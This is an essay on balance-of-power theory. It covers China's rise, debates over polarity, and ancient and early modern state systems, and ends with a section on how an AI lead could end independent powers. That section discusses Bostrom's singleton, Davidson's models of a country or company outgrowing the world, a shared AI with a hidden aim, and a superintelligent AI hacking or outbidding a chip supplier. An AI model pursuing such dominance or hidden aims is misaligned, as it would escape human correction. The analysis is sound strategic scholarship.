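Waltz concedes in his own article that weak and divided states may be unable to combine against a hegemon "despite ample provocation", and that the western hemisphere has long been in this condition. In 1965 the United States sent some 23,000 troops to the Dominican Republic within about a week, and no state in the region could have stopped it. American dominance of the hemisphere has lasted more than a century without producing a local counterweight. Hegemony evidently leads to balance only if some of the other states are large enough to counter the hegemon.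 After 1991 the rest of the world still contained such states, and the largest was growing quickly.

### China's rise and the arithmetic of catching up

Waltz could not date the return of a balance, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. Suppose that the leader's economy is R times the size of the challenger's, and that they grow at steady annual rates of *l* and *c*. The ratio between them then shrinks at the rate *c* − *l*, and it reaches one after

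t = ln(R) / (c − l)

years. If the leader is five times as large and the challenger grows 6 percentage points faster, this gives 1.609 divided by 0.06, or about 27 years. The formula treats growth as continuous. With annual growth rates of 8 and 2 per cent it would take about 28 years.

| Leader's size relative to challenger | 6 points faster | 3 points faster | 1 point faster |
|---|---|---|---|
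| 5 times | 27 years | 54 years | 161 years |
| 2 times | 12 years | 23 years | 69 years |
| 1.6 times | 8 years | 16 years | 47 years |

The difference in growth rates matters much more than the starting ratio. A challenger two and a half times as far behind does not need two and a half times as long to catch up, because the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio, but halving the difference in growth rates always doubles the wait. Any technology that raised growth only in the leading country, as some people expect of AI, could stop the challenger from catching up.

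China's record fits the formula surprisingly well. On the IMF's price-adjusted figures, the American economy was about five times the size of China's in 1991. Over the next quarter-century, China's officially reported growth was about 7 percentage points a year faster than America's. At that rate China would catch up in 23 years, and it did overtake the United States in the mid-2010s. In 2000 Waltz thought China could keep growing at 7 to 9 per cent a year for another decade or more, but it averaged over 10 per cent for the next ten years.

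At exchange rates, however, the American economy was about sixteen times the size of China's in 1991 and still about 1.6 times as large in 2025. China's economy went from roughly three-quarters the size of the American one in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2025, because its currency weakened and its prices rose much more slowly than American prices. If China's economy, measured in dollars, grows 3 percentage points a year faster than the American economy, it will catch up in about 16 years, but with a 1-point advantage it will need nearly half a century, and China's population is already shrinking.

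An equal economy would not immediately give China equal military power. Fleets and bases take decades to build, and in 2024 the United States still spent about three times as much on its military as China did. At the end of 2025 China had three aircraft carriers and the United States had eleven. But China needs fewer forces to oppose the United States near the Chinese coast than the United States needs to operate there.

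China's rise is the strongest evidence that a closed system can produce a new counterweight from within. China added no large territory and needed no outside power to rescue it. It grew largely by trading with the leading power and its allies, and American governments supported its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. They seem to have expected trade to make China a partner, or at least expected to have plenty of time to respond if it did not.

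A would-be hegemon can see a rival growing inside the system and may try to stop it early. Both superpowers considered doing this to China. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear installations before it could test a bomb. They raised the idea of joint action with the Soviet government, which was not interested, and President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react if the Soviet Union struck the same installations. The Nixon administration made clear that it would not approve.

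China got through its most vulnerable years as a nuclear power while there were two rival superpowers, each with reason to care what the other did to China. By the time the United States was the only superpower, China could probably retaliate against an attack. A new power might not rise as easily under a single dominant state that felt threatened from the start. The American controls on exports of advanced computer chips, which began in 2022, are an attempt to slow China at a stage when no country could safely attack it.

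### One, two or three great powers

Scholars still disagree about how far the balance has returned. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue that the world has neither two poles nor several, though they grant that the United States is less dominant than it was twenty years earlier. In *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply*, their October 2023 answer to critics, they define polarity as the distribution of the resources that states can use to pursue their aims. They conclude that the system is still closer to unipolarity than to anything else, citing the size of the American economy and armed forces, the country's many leading technology firms and its alliances.

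Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, agrees that the United States is the most powerful country but thinks Brooks and Wohlforth's own indicators show that the unipolar era is over. The most powerful country can still have peers, as Britain did for much of the nineteenth century.

Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* defines polarity as the number of great powers and counts two, the United States and China. Mearsheimer and Defense Priorities both count three. Mearsheimer requires a great power to have nuclear forces that can survive an attack and an army that could make a conventional war with the strongest state long and damaging. He includes Russia despite its producing about 2 per cent of world output at exchange rates, although its difficulty in defeating Ukraine makes it more doubtful that its army meets his test.

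Politicians generally prefer a larger number of powers. Mohan (2026), in *The Multipolar Delusion*, describes a consensus from Washington to New Delhi that power has spread to many centres, and objects that people now treat it as self-evident. In a Foreign Affairs (2025) podcast, the interviewer put a similar objection to Emma Ashford, an analyst invited to defend the multipolar view. The interviewer argued that President Trump has used American power very aggressively and without much regard for allies, and has got away with it partly because the United States is still so strong. IP Quarterly's *The Wider View* describes the same behaviour as a habit left over from the unipolar decades, and says American rivals are learning to exploit it.

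Much of this disagreement is about how strong a state must be to count as a great power. A low threshold is right for judging whether one state could rule a closed world, because a state can refuse the leader's orders without being its equal. Russia and China could each inflict unbearable losses on a state that tried to conquer them, and neither lets the United States run its foreign policy. By that standard the world has at least three great powers, and it has avoided a single ruler without outside help.

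Rescuing another state takes more than this, because the rescuer must be able to send forces a long way and keep them there. Only the United States can now do that on a large scale in several regions. Kagan (2026) argues in *America vs. the World* that it still has the strength to provide security around the world but no longer wants to. If Kagan is right, the largest states can still defend themselves, but a smaller state under attack has less reason to expect rescue than at any time since 1945.

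## Whether outsiders restored the balance or conquered: the record of other state systems

Europe's outside powers usually fought against whichever state was about to dominate the continent, but outsiders in other state systems often came to dominate the system themselves. Persia kept the Greek cities divided for a time, but Rome came to Greece as a protector and later ruled it, and Qin, a state on the western edge of ancient China, conquered all its rivals. If that was the usual pattern, a closed world loses less by having no outside powers than the European record suggests.

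### How often balances lasted

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests Waltz's claim that hegemony leads to balance against eight cases covering more than two thousand years, none of them from modern Europe. The cases include the Near East under Assyria, the Greek cities, ancient India, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia under Chinese leadership. Kaufman and colleagues published the full studies as a book the same year.

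The researchers called a system balanced if it had two or more leading powers, and hegemonic if one state controlled most of it. They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check the power that might dominate the whole system, even if a weaker neighbour worried it more. They therefore classed a king who allied with Assyria against a local enemy as bandwagoning, even if his motives were defensive.

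In these cases the result was hegemony "over and over again", and the researchers found no general tendency toward balance. They also looked at whether states had tried to balance, since a theory can correctly predict what governments attempt even if they fail. Balancing was difficult partly because governments often could not tell which rising state was the real danger, and weakening an old hegemon might clear the way for a new one. In addition, a reform that strengthens a state usually harms somebody powerful inside it, who then resists the reform.

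The book's conclusion also draws on a larger data set, covering more than forty systems over 7,500 years. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) reports that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common in these data. Europe was exceptional because no single power ever dominated it. The even split counts against Waltz's claim, but much less strongly than the case studies alone do.

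The same article adds that most systems moved toward dominance by one power over time. It gives China as the extreme case, saying that a system of separate states never returned there after 221 BC. This is wrong, because three states fought over China for much of the third century AD, and three others did so in the sixth. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* uses both periods as examples of systems with three great powers. But one state reunited China each time, in 280 and in 589, so the pull toward unity does seem to have been strong.

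*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) challenged the 2007 study in the journal that had published it, and the 2007 team replied in the same issue. The choice of cases is one reason for caution, because a sample drawn from well-documented systems may contain too many that ended in empires. Historians know most about those systems, partly because empires keep records.

Whether a system counts as a case of balance or hegemony also depends on whether one looks at its ending or at most of its history. The Chinese system ended in hegemony, but it lasted 435 years, from 656 to 221 BC, and for roughly the first 370 of them no state was clearly about to win.

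Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, addresses part of this problem by separating theories of why states balance from theories of why power is sometimes evenly spread. States can resist a rising power and lose, and power can stay evenly spread because every state is too weak to conquer the others. Nexon rejected the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory in his post on Duck of Minerva but allowed that a weaker one might survive. It would keep Waltz's account of what states do and drop his prediction of how the system turns out. This weaker version is about all of the theory that is consistent with the 2007 study.

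### How an expanding empire creates opponents

Even when an empire's victims fail to unite, its growth can bring new opponents into the system, a process called system expansion. Kaufman and colleagues expect this regularly wherever a system has land borders, because each annexation brings the empire up against tribes farther out. A new opponent may only block the empire's next advance, without restoring a balance inside the system.

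The Xiongnu, nomads of the steppe, stopped China from expanding north, but they had no reason to bring back the states that Qin had conquered, and they did not try. In 215 BC the First Emperor of Qin, who had united China six years earlier, sent an army to drive them from their pastures in the great bend of the Yellow River. Within about a decade a leader called Modun had united the steppe tribes, and in 200 BC he surrounded the first Han emperor and his army near modern Datong. For more than sixty years afterwards, the Han court sent the Xiongnu silk and grain to keep the peace.

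In the Near East the process went further. Assyrian kings had spent two centuries raiding the Medes, a people of the Iranian highlands, for horses and tribute. In 612 BC the Medes joined Babylon, which Assyria had never controlled for long, and together they destroyed Nineveh, the Assyrian capital. The region then had something like a balance for about sixty years. Then Cyrus of Persia, whose homeland lay in the same highlands, defeated the Medes and took Babylon in 539 BC, creating an empire far larger than Assyria's had been.

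So the power that broke a hegemon and the power that replaced it both came from the border. This fits the count by Inoue and colleagues, in which most record-breaking empires probably came from the margins. The timing was also unpredictable, since the Xiongnu took a few years to organise and the Medes perhaps two centuries.

### Persia and the Greek cities

Persia first tried to conquer mainland Greece. Xerxes invaded in 480 BC with an army that was too large to live off the land and depended on ships for much of its food. He lost a large part of his fleet at Salamis and went home, and the next year an alliance of about thirty Greek cities defeated the army he had left behind. Kaufman and colleagues consider the Aegean and the Hellespont, the strait between Europe and Asia, an important barrier to Persian expansion. Many Greek cities had submitted to Xerxes or fought for him, so the barrier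 probably mattered at least as much as Greek unity in stopping Persia.

After 479 BC Persia never sent another army to conquer Greece, but it found a cheaper way to influence Greek politics when the two leading cities, Athens and Sparta, went to war. Athens had turned its alliance against Persia into an empire that included Greek cities on the coast of Asia, which the Persian king regarded as his. In 412 BC, after Athens had lost a large expedition in Sicily, Persian governors began paying for a Spartan fleet. In return, Sparta accepted the king's claim to those cities.

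The help was irregular at first. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenian exile Alcibiades advised the governor Tissaphernes to let the two sides wear each other out and not to give either command of both land and sea. From 407 BC the king's son Cyrus paid far more generously. His money let the Spartan commander Lysander offer rowers higher wages than Athens could and replace the ships he lost. Athens lost its last fleet in 405 BC and surrendered the following year.

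Sparta then became the strongest power in Greece and sent an army to Asia to fight Persia. Persia changed sides and distributed silver among politicians in Thebes, Corinth and Argos. Those cities and Athens went to war with Sparta in 395 BC, and the Spartans had to recall their army from Asia. Its commander, King Agesilaus, reportedly joked that the Persian king had driven him out with thousands of archers, meaning Persian coins, which were stamped with an archer. A Persian fleet under an Athenian admiral, Conon, destroyed Spartan naval power in 394 BC, and Persian money helped rebuild the walls of Athens.

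When Athens began to recover its overseas power and help rebels against Persia, the king went back to supporting Sparta. In 386 BC he dictated a peace that gave him the Greek cities of Asia and declared that the other Greek cities should be independent. The independence clause broke up most of the leagues through which one Greek city could control others.

Persia behaved much like Morgenthau's balancer during these years because it had failed to conquer the cities of mainland Greece and found sending silver cheaper than another invasion. Those cities kept their independence, but the Greeks of Asia lost their freedom under this arrangement. When a balance depends on an outsider's interests, the outsider also has a reason to keep the members quarrelling, so the Greeks fought almost continually for another fifty years.

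It ended when another outsider, Macedon, became powerful on the northern edge. Macedon was a weak kingdom when its future king, Philip II, spent several years as a hostage in Thebes, then the leading military power in Greece. He later built an army that improved on those of the Greeks, much as the theory of system expansion would predict. In 340 BC Persian governors helped the city of Perinthus hold out against him, but Persia made no serious effort to save Athens and Thebes, which he defeated two years later at Chaeronea. By 330 BC his son Alexander had conquered Persia as well.

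### The appeal to Rome

Alexander's generals fought over his empire, and by the third century BC three kingdoms dominated the eastern Mediterranean. The Antigonids ruled Macedon, the Seleucids ruled much of western Asia and the Ptolemies ruled Egypt. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* treats these kingdoms as another three-power system and argues that when one of three powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race each other for its territory.

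Ptolemy IV of Egypt died in 204 BC and left the throne to a small child while much of the south of the country was in revolt. Antiochus III, the Seleucid king, then invaded the Ptolemies' lands in Syria, and Philip V of Macedon attacked cities around the Aegean, several of them allied to Egypt. The historian Polybius wrote that the two kings had secretly agreed to divide the child's possessions, though modern scholars disagree about the terms.

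Rhodes, a trading republic, and Pergamum, a small kingdom in western Asia Minor, fought Philip at sea in 201 BC but could not stop him. That autumn they sent envoys to ask Rome for help. Athens and Egypt also appealed to Rome. Rome had just beaten Carthage after a seventeen-year war in which Philip had allied with the Carthaginian general Hannibal. The Roman assembly was so tired of fighting that it voted down the first proposal for war, and the consul had to propose it again.

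At first Rome seemed to restore the balance, as the states that invited it had hoped. It defeated Philip in 197 BC, confined him to Macedon and announced at the Isthmian Games of 196 BC that the Greeks were free. By the end of 194 BC it had withdrawn all its soldiers.

But the Greeks kept quarrelling and inviting outsiders. The Aetolians, allies of Rome who thought it had cheated them of their share, invited Antiochus to liberate Greece in 192 BC. Rome drove him out, beat him again in Asia, and in 188 BC took nearly all of Asia Minor and most of his fleet from him. It kept none of this land and gave most of it to Pergamum and Rhodes. By the time Rome began annexing territory, there had long been no state able to refuse it.

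The change was plain by 168 BC, when Rome destroyed the Macedonian kingdom and divided it into four republics. That summer Antiochus IV was about to take Alexandria. The Roman envoy Popillius Laenas handed him the Senate's order to leave Egypt, drew a circle round him in the sand and told him to answer before stepping out of it. Antiochus withdrew. Rhodes had offered to mediate between Rome and Macedon during the war, and Rome punished it by opening a duty-free port at Delos. Rhodian envoys later told the Senate that their harbour revenue had fallen from a million drachmas a year to 150,000.

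ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), from a historian's blog, uses Rome's earlier wars in Italy to explain the change in how smaller states behave. Most states gain by opposing the leading power while balancing is still possible, but once it becomes impossible they gain by supporting that power, because a useful client can hope to keep some independence. Their interests can change back just as quickly if the hegemon suffers a setback. After Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, Capua and much of southern Italy joined him, although enough allies stayed loyal for Rome to recover. The Rhodians seem to have made a similar judgement too early when they offered to mediate, because Rome's difficulties that year were only temporary.

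The Greeks may not have been able to tell from Rome's militarism what kind of state they were inviting, since Philip and Antiochus were hardly peaceful either. According to the blogger ahorbinski's notes on a 2006 book by Arthur Eckstein, Eckstein agrees that Rome was highly militarised and that its leaders prized success in war. But he objects to treating this as the explanation for its empire, because the surrounding state system also shaped Rome's behaviour. Rome stood out in 201 BC because its only rival in the west had just surrendered and it could raise armies year after year from its Italian allies.

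### How Qin conquered from the edge

Qin belonged to the Chinese system and lay at its western edge, so it is more like Russia in Europe than like the United States. For most of its history it was also a fairly reassuring neighbour. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, a comparison of ancient China with early modern Europe, Hui writes that Qin even acted as a balancer. Jin and Chu both sought its support during their long rivalry, and in 505 BC it saved Chu from conquest by Wu.

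The Chinese states were good at stopping one another from dominating the system in this period. Hui counts five that tried before Qin, one of them twice. Alliances checked some of them, while others expanded too far or fell apart in internal struggles. A statesman in 360 BC who knew this history might well have concluded that such attempts always fail.

Qin had lost important territory to its neighbour Wei between 419 and 385 BC. From 356 BC it carried out reforms, many of them copied from Wei. It gave land to every registered man and taxed him heavily, drafted the whole male population for war, and rewarded soldiers for victories with land and honours. It replaced aristocrats with appointed officials and extended its administration down to individual households. Hui thinks Qin's methods were mostly old but applied more thoroughly than anywhere else.

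The reforms changed how Qin behaved toward other states, as Hui's count of wars involving at least one great power shows.

| | 656–357 BC | 356–221 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 161 | 95 |
| Wars that Qin started | 11 (7 per cent) | 51 (54 per cent) |

Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it started in the second period. Other states responded with an alliance only eight times. Three of those alliances defeated Qin, though never decisively, and Qin defeated or broke up the other five.

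From the 330s BC, the six other leading states had a policy of uniting against Qin, called *hezong*. But they also fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often attacked a state whose army was busy elsewhere. For decades it was not obvious that Qin was the main danger, because Qi, in the east, was at least as strong. In 284 BC, when most of the states that might have stopped Qin had been badly weakened, an alliance crushed Qi, the strongest of them.

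Qin answered *hezong* with *lianheng*, a policy of dividing its opponents that relied heavily on deceit and bribery. When Qi and Chu were allied in 312 BC, Qin offered Chu's king 600 *li* of land (a *li* was about half a kilometre) to break the alliance. He broke it, but Qin gave him only six *li*. He attacked Qin in a rage, lost, and had to give up land of his own, while Qi did not intervene.

Qin later found that it could have good generals removed by bribing their governments. It did this to Zhao's commander during a war in which Zhao had been resisting successfully, and destroyed Zhao's army in 260 BC. Three years later Qin held about half the territory in the system. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander from Wei still drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne. The king dismissed him,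 and the alliance dissolved. Hui argues that unification could not be stopped after roughly this point.

Han Fei, a philosopher who lived through these decades, thought smaller states had no good choice left. Those that submitted to Qin lost land a piece at a time, and those that went to rescue their neighbours wore out their own armies. Qin also killed enemy soldiers in large numbers after its victories so that the losers could not recover. From 236 BC Qin stopped taking land in pieces and moved quickly, before another alliance could form. Han fell in 230 BC and Qi, the last, in 221 BC.

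### Why Europe was harder to unite

Europe had alliances, ambitious kings and frequent wars just as China did. *Balancing in Ancient China* observes that states in both places tried to balance, and attributes the difference to Qin's strategies. Hui agrees but gives equal attention to the European bidders' inability to govern what they conquered.

The French kings and the Habsburgs raised money by borrowing against future taxes and selling public offices, and hired many of their soldiers from military contractors. These methods produced large armies quickly, but the armies mutinied when pay was late, officeholders kept much of the revenue, and debts grew. Hui calls the methods "self-weakening expedients" and describes the rivalry between France and the Habsburgs as a balance of weaknesses. Neither side could keep fighting long enough to defeat the other completely.

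Revolutionary France abolished most of this. It introduced mass conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to uniting Europe by conquest, as Qin had united China. Hui gives several reasons why he did not get further. France had to invent its reforms in a few years, while Qin had been able to copy its neighbours' reforms gradually. The French Revolution also alarmed every other government, whereas Qin's reforms had looked like a continuation of existing practice. Finally, most European states still had weak administrations, which left a conqueror less to take over and use.

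If Hui is right, Charles V and Philip II would probably have failed to master Europe even without the Ottomans or the English, because they could not pay for the conquest. Outside powers would then have been decisive mainly in three of Dehio's six cases, Napoleon's attempt and Germany's two, which had modern states behind them.

Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman offer another explanation in *Anarchy and Empire* (2024). They compare Europe with the Near East, which the Ottomans conquered, and greater China, which the Manchus conquered. According to a King's College London summary of a talk by Sharman, both conquerors combined the fighting methods of the steppe with those of settled states, which gave them the strength to conquer on a large scale.

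They then had to persuade people to accept them, or at least not to unite against them. Phillips and Sharman call this "cultural statecraft". It included taking over existing symbols of imperial rule and appealing to different peoples in different terms. A Manchu emperor could be a Confucian ruler to the Chinese, a khan to the Mongols and a patron of Buddhism to the Tibetans. This was hard to do in Europe after the Reformation, since a ruler who championed the Catholic Church lost Protestant support. Nationalism later made it harder too, as Napoleon found in Spain.

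Phillips (2021), in *How the East Was Won*, finds much the same strategy in the Asian empires of the Mughals, the Manchus and the British in India. All three groups of conquerors were outsiders, greatly outnumbered by the local population. According to Wyatt's (2024) review of the book, they came from the "steppe and sea frontiers" of settled Asia, used trade to pay for expensive armies, and built coalitions of many different peoples.

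Outsiders who conquered often had help from people who wanted a rescuer. In 1644, rebels captured Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. Wu Sangui, a Ming general guarding a pass near the Great Wall, let the Manchu army through to help him defeat the rebels. The Manchus took Beijing, and their dynasty ruled China until 1912.

Hui and Phillips seem to disagree about whether conquerors succeed by ruthlessness or by persuasion, but their cases may show that each works at a different stage. Qin relied mainly on force and fear, and its dynasty collapsed within fifteen years of unification. The Manchus also killed a great many people, but they gave Chinese officials a reason to serve them, and their dynasty lasted more than two and a half centuries.

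### What separates a rescuer from a conqueror

Britain helped to keep the European system divided at the same time as it was conquering the Indian one. In June 1757 it was fighting alongside Prussia against France, Austria and Russia, and within a year it was paying Prussia a large subsidy. That same June, the East India Company, with a few thousand troops, overthrew the ruler of Bengal after conspiring with one of his generals. By 1765 the Company was collecting Bengal's taxes. Because the same country did both, neither national character nor a preference for balance can explain the difference.

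Britain acted differently in Europe and India largely because it had different means in each. It could never keep an army on the European continent large enough to control it, and several states there could have driven a British army out. In India, the East India Company hired Indian soldiers and paid them from Indian taxes, so each conquest helped pay for the next. A comparison of the main cases suggests that an outsider's ability to take and hold territory generally mattered, as did the presence of another power able to oppose it.

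| Outsider | Could it keep an army there and make conquest pay? | Was another power able to stop it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persia in Greece, 412–386 BC | No, after its defeats in 480–479 BC | Yes, Athens and Sparta | Mainland cities stayed divided |
| Rome in Greece, 200–146 BC | Yes | No, after 190 BC | Roman rule |
| Qin in China, 356–221 BC | Yes, by moving forward in short steps | Not after about 260 BC | Conquest |
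| Manchus in China, from 1644 | Yes, with many Chinese troops | No | Conquest |
| Britain in Europe, 1689–1945 | No | Yes, several | No British conquest |
| Britain in India, from 1757 | Yes, with Indian troops and taxes | Less and less, after France's defeat there in 1761 | Conquest |

These six cases show that an outsider's first actions are a poor guide to its later ones. Rome withdrew completely from Greece in 194 BC but later conquered it, and Qin spent centuries helping other states to resist before it conquered them. Persia first tried to conquer Greece but later left most of it alone. The cases were chosen because they are well known, so they do not prove a rule.

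The qualities that enable an outsider to defeat a state bidding for dominance can also enable it to take that state's place. Of the four conditions for a rescue in Dehio's account, only motive distinguishes a rescuer from a conqueror.

A second outsider is a better safeguard against conquest by the first. Britain and Russia were each wary of what the other might gain in Europe, as the United States and the Soviet Union were after 1945. The Greeks had no such protection in 201 BC, because Carthage, which might have given Rome a reason to keep its armies in the west, had surrendered a few months earlier. Italy had two strong outsiders after 1494, France and Spain, whose decades of rivalry delayed the loss of most of its independence but did not prevent it. Two outsiders evidently offer less protection when both want land than when each mainly wants to keep the other from taking it.

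Water protects states less reliably than it seems to. Kaufman and colleagues point out that the sea obstructed the Persians but became one of Rome's main routes for moving troops and supplies. They found that geography had no consistent effect across their cases, because its effect depends on ships, roads and organisation. This is some evidence against Mearsheimer's confidence in oceans as barriers, although ancient armies did not have to land against machine guns and aircraft.

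### How far these cases bear on a global system

None of these systems was closed, so they are not direct evidence of what happens when no outside powers remain. In 1945 the world lost powers that might have conquered it as well as powers that might have rescued it, and in the systems outside Europe, conquerors were at least as common as rescuers. A closed system would have protected China in 1643 and the Greek states in 190 BC from outside conquest.

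It is harder to see a benefit in the loss of system expansion. An empire that ruled the whole world would face no equivalent of the Xiongnu or the Medes, and any opposition would have to organise inside territory that the empire already policed. Hegemony should be most secure when a conqueror can administer the territory it takes and no new powers appear at its border. In a closed system no new powers can arrive from outside, but it is still an open question whether a conqueror could administer what it took.

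Conquest is probably less profitable than it was in the ancient world. Robert Gilpin, whom Kaufman and colleagues discuss, argued that power in farming societies came directly from controlling land, so a larger state was normally richer and stronger. A conqueror now gets less from land and more from skilled people, who can leave, work badly or fight back. Scholars still dispute this. Germany extracted a great deal of wealth from occupied France between 1940 and 1944, which suggests that a brutal enough occupier can profit from an industrial country for at least a few years.

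Far more people also feel attached to a nation now than in the past. Kaufman and colleagues note that people with a strong local identity resist imperial rule more fiercely, and that international acceptance of self-determination helped bring down the European colonial empires. The Greeks of Rhodes or Pergamum cared about their cities, but no ancient empire faced the equivalent of a mass nationalist movement with modern weapons and foreign sympathisers.

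The biggest difference between the Warring States system and today's is nuclear weapons. Qin could knock Zhao out of contention by destroying one army, and the remaining states together were then no longer a match for it. If Zhao and the others had had second-strike nuclear forces, Qin's last fifteen years of conquest would have been impossible. Those forces would have done less to prevent the earlier bribery, broken promises and seizures of small pieces of land.

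Only those earlier stages can recur in a closed system. Rome and the Manchus came from outside, which no state can do now, but Qin had belonged to the Chinese system for centuries before it began to win. Its neighbours knew it well and had often welcomed its help. For about seventy years after its reforms began, most of them seemed to have more reason to fear another state.

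## Why an AI order might have no outside

Qin took 135 years to go from its first reforms to its last conquest, and Rome took more than fifty to go from protecting the Greeks to ruling them. Some AI researchers think a state or company with much better AI than its rivals could gain similar dominance within a few years. It would rise in a system that already has no outside powers, and it might leave no independent powers inside that system either.

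An AI order could end up with no outside in three ways. A state or company could outgrow all the others combined. Countries could remain separate but come to depend on the same few AI systems, so that a fault or hidden aim in one system would be present everywhere. Or a leader still weaker than its rivals combined could act before they formed a coalition. An argument against one of these often does not rule out the others. For example, slow economic growth would prevent a state or company from outgrowing the rest, but it would not prevent a shared fault.

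### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world without independent powers a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, one far better than people at almost all mental work. Bostrom also counts a moral code if so many people follow and enforce it that nobody gains by rejecting it. The idea is therefore broader than the world governments that Russell and Wendt had in mind, though stricter in one respect. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach, because they would be outside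 powers.

Bostrom saw advantages in a good singleton, which could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for space. But he also wrote that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket," and he worried that a bad one would escape outside correction, as Caplan feared a world tyranny would. This worry extends to ordinary mistakes. If a singleton adopted a ruinous economic system, no other country would be left to outperform it.

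Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He argued partly from the long growth of political units from bands to nation states, which is weak evidence for the same reasons that Taagepera's curves are. The rest of his case was about technology. A group with a large enough lead in AI could use it to stop anyone else from catching up. In 2014 he called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one big enough for its holder to overcome all rivals combined.

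### Outgrowing everyone else

The formula for a challenger catching up can also show how quickly a leader pulls away. If the leader has a share *s* of the world's productive capacity and grows faster than the rest by *g* a year, it passes everybody else combined after

t = ln((1 − s) / s) / g

years. With 40 per cent of capacity, the leader faces a rest of the world 1.5 times its size. If it grows 20 percentage points a year faster, it passes them in ln(1.5) / 0.2, or about two years.

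The United States entered the Second World War 27 months after it began in Europe. A leader that started with 40 per cent in September 1939 and kept that growth advantage would have passed all the others combined about three months before Pearl Harbor. By the Normandy landings it would have had about 63 per cent.

| Leader's growth advantage | From 25 to 50 per cent | From 40 to 50 per cent | From 40 to 90 per cent |
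|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points a year | 22 years | 8 years | 52 years |
| 20 points a year | 5.5 years | 2 years | 13 years |
| 100 points a year | 13 months | 5 months | 2.6 years |

The leader would overtake the rest of the world combined long before it could dominate them. If its capacity grew 20 percentage points a year faster than theirs, it would need another eleven years to go from half of the world's capacity to nine-tenths, and for much of that time a united opposition could still put up a serious fight. Such a growth advantage is far outside experience, since China outgrew the United States by only about 7 points a year in its best quarter-century.

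Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, explains why AI might produce a much larger gap. It considers what would follow from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI and robots that can do nearly all human work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, so its growth rate would rise as it grew. Davidson illustrates this with

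Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is the same for everyone. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one bloc has 60 per cent of world output and everyone else has 40. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, it is six times the size of the rest. When it has grown a hundredfold, it is 51 times their size and has about 98 per cent of the total. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth so dramatically.

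In this model, a leader is sure to win only if it starts with more than half of the world economy. A leader with 40 per cent loses if the other 60 per cent trade freely with one another, because together they are the larger economy and grow faster. The two-year calculation therefore depends on the rest of the world being unable to pool its strength, which is the point in dispute.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise that share above half, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A quarter can't rise eightfold, so the comparison has to use the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's. An eightfold rise in that ratio, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about 73 per cent. The parallel is not close, because on Maddison's figures Britain never produced much more than 9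 per cent of world output, and other countries copied its machines over the generations it took to get there. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Early leads in growth can last. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed.

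The objection Davidson takes most seriously to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that others would copy its technology. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model by imitating and improving on American training methods. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. In Davidson's example, an American AI instructs German workers in how to build new robots with German machines, and the robots end up in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group making that effort after a coup, or a bloc of allies making it against authoritarian rivals.

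In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson debated this with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo argued that people take products apart and copy them at a human pace, so if the leader's research ran a hundred times faster than normal, a copy would be obsolete before it worked, and a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. Davidson replied that the Europeans would have AI to help them copy. He added that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would get round ASML, perhaps by hacking it or by outbidding it for its suppliers.

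The fifty-year figure depends on the assumption that everything speeds up together. Even if AI produced fifty years' worth of aircraft and power station designs, the aircraft and power stations would still have to be built and tested. Davidson is more doubtful than Kokotajlo that factories will multiply within months, and nobody has much evidence on that point.

A single company would have to grow even more. Davidson imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and buys $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, the company would need nearly nine years to overtake the rest of the world, and its government could step in at any point. He thought success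 was unlikely but "strikingly plausible", and later raised his estimate of how fast capital could double.

Davidson also considers how expansion into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the rest could be collected only in space. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output when space became usable might claim 90 per cent of the solar system. The world would again have an open frontier in Mackinder's sense, but one country would own most of it.

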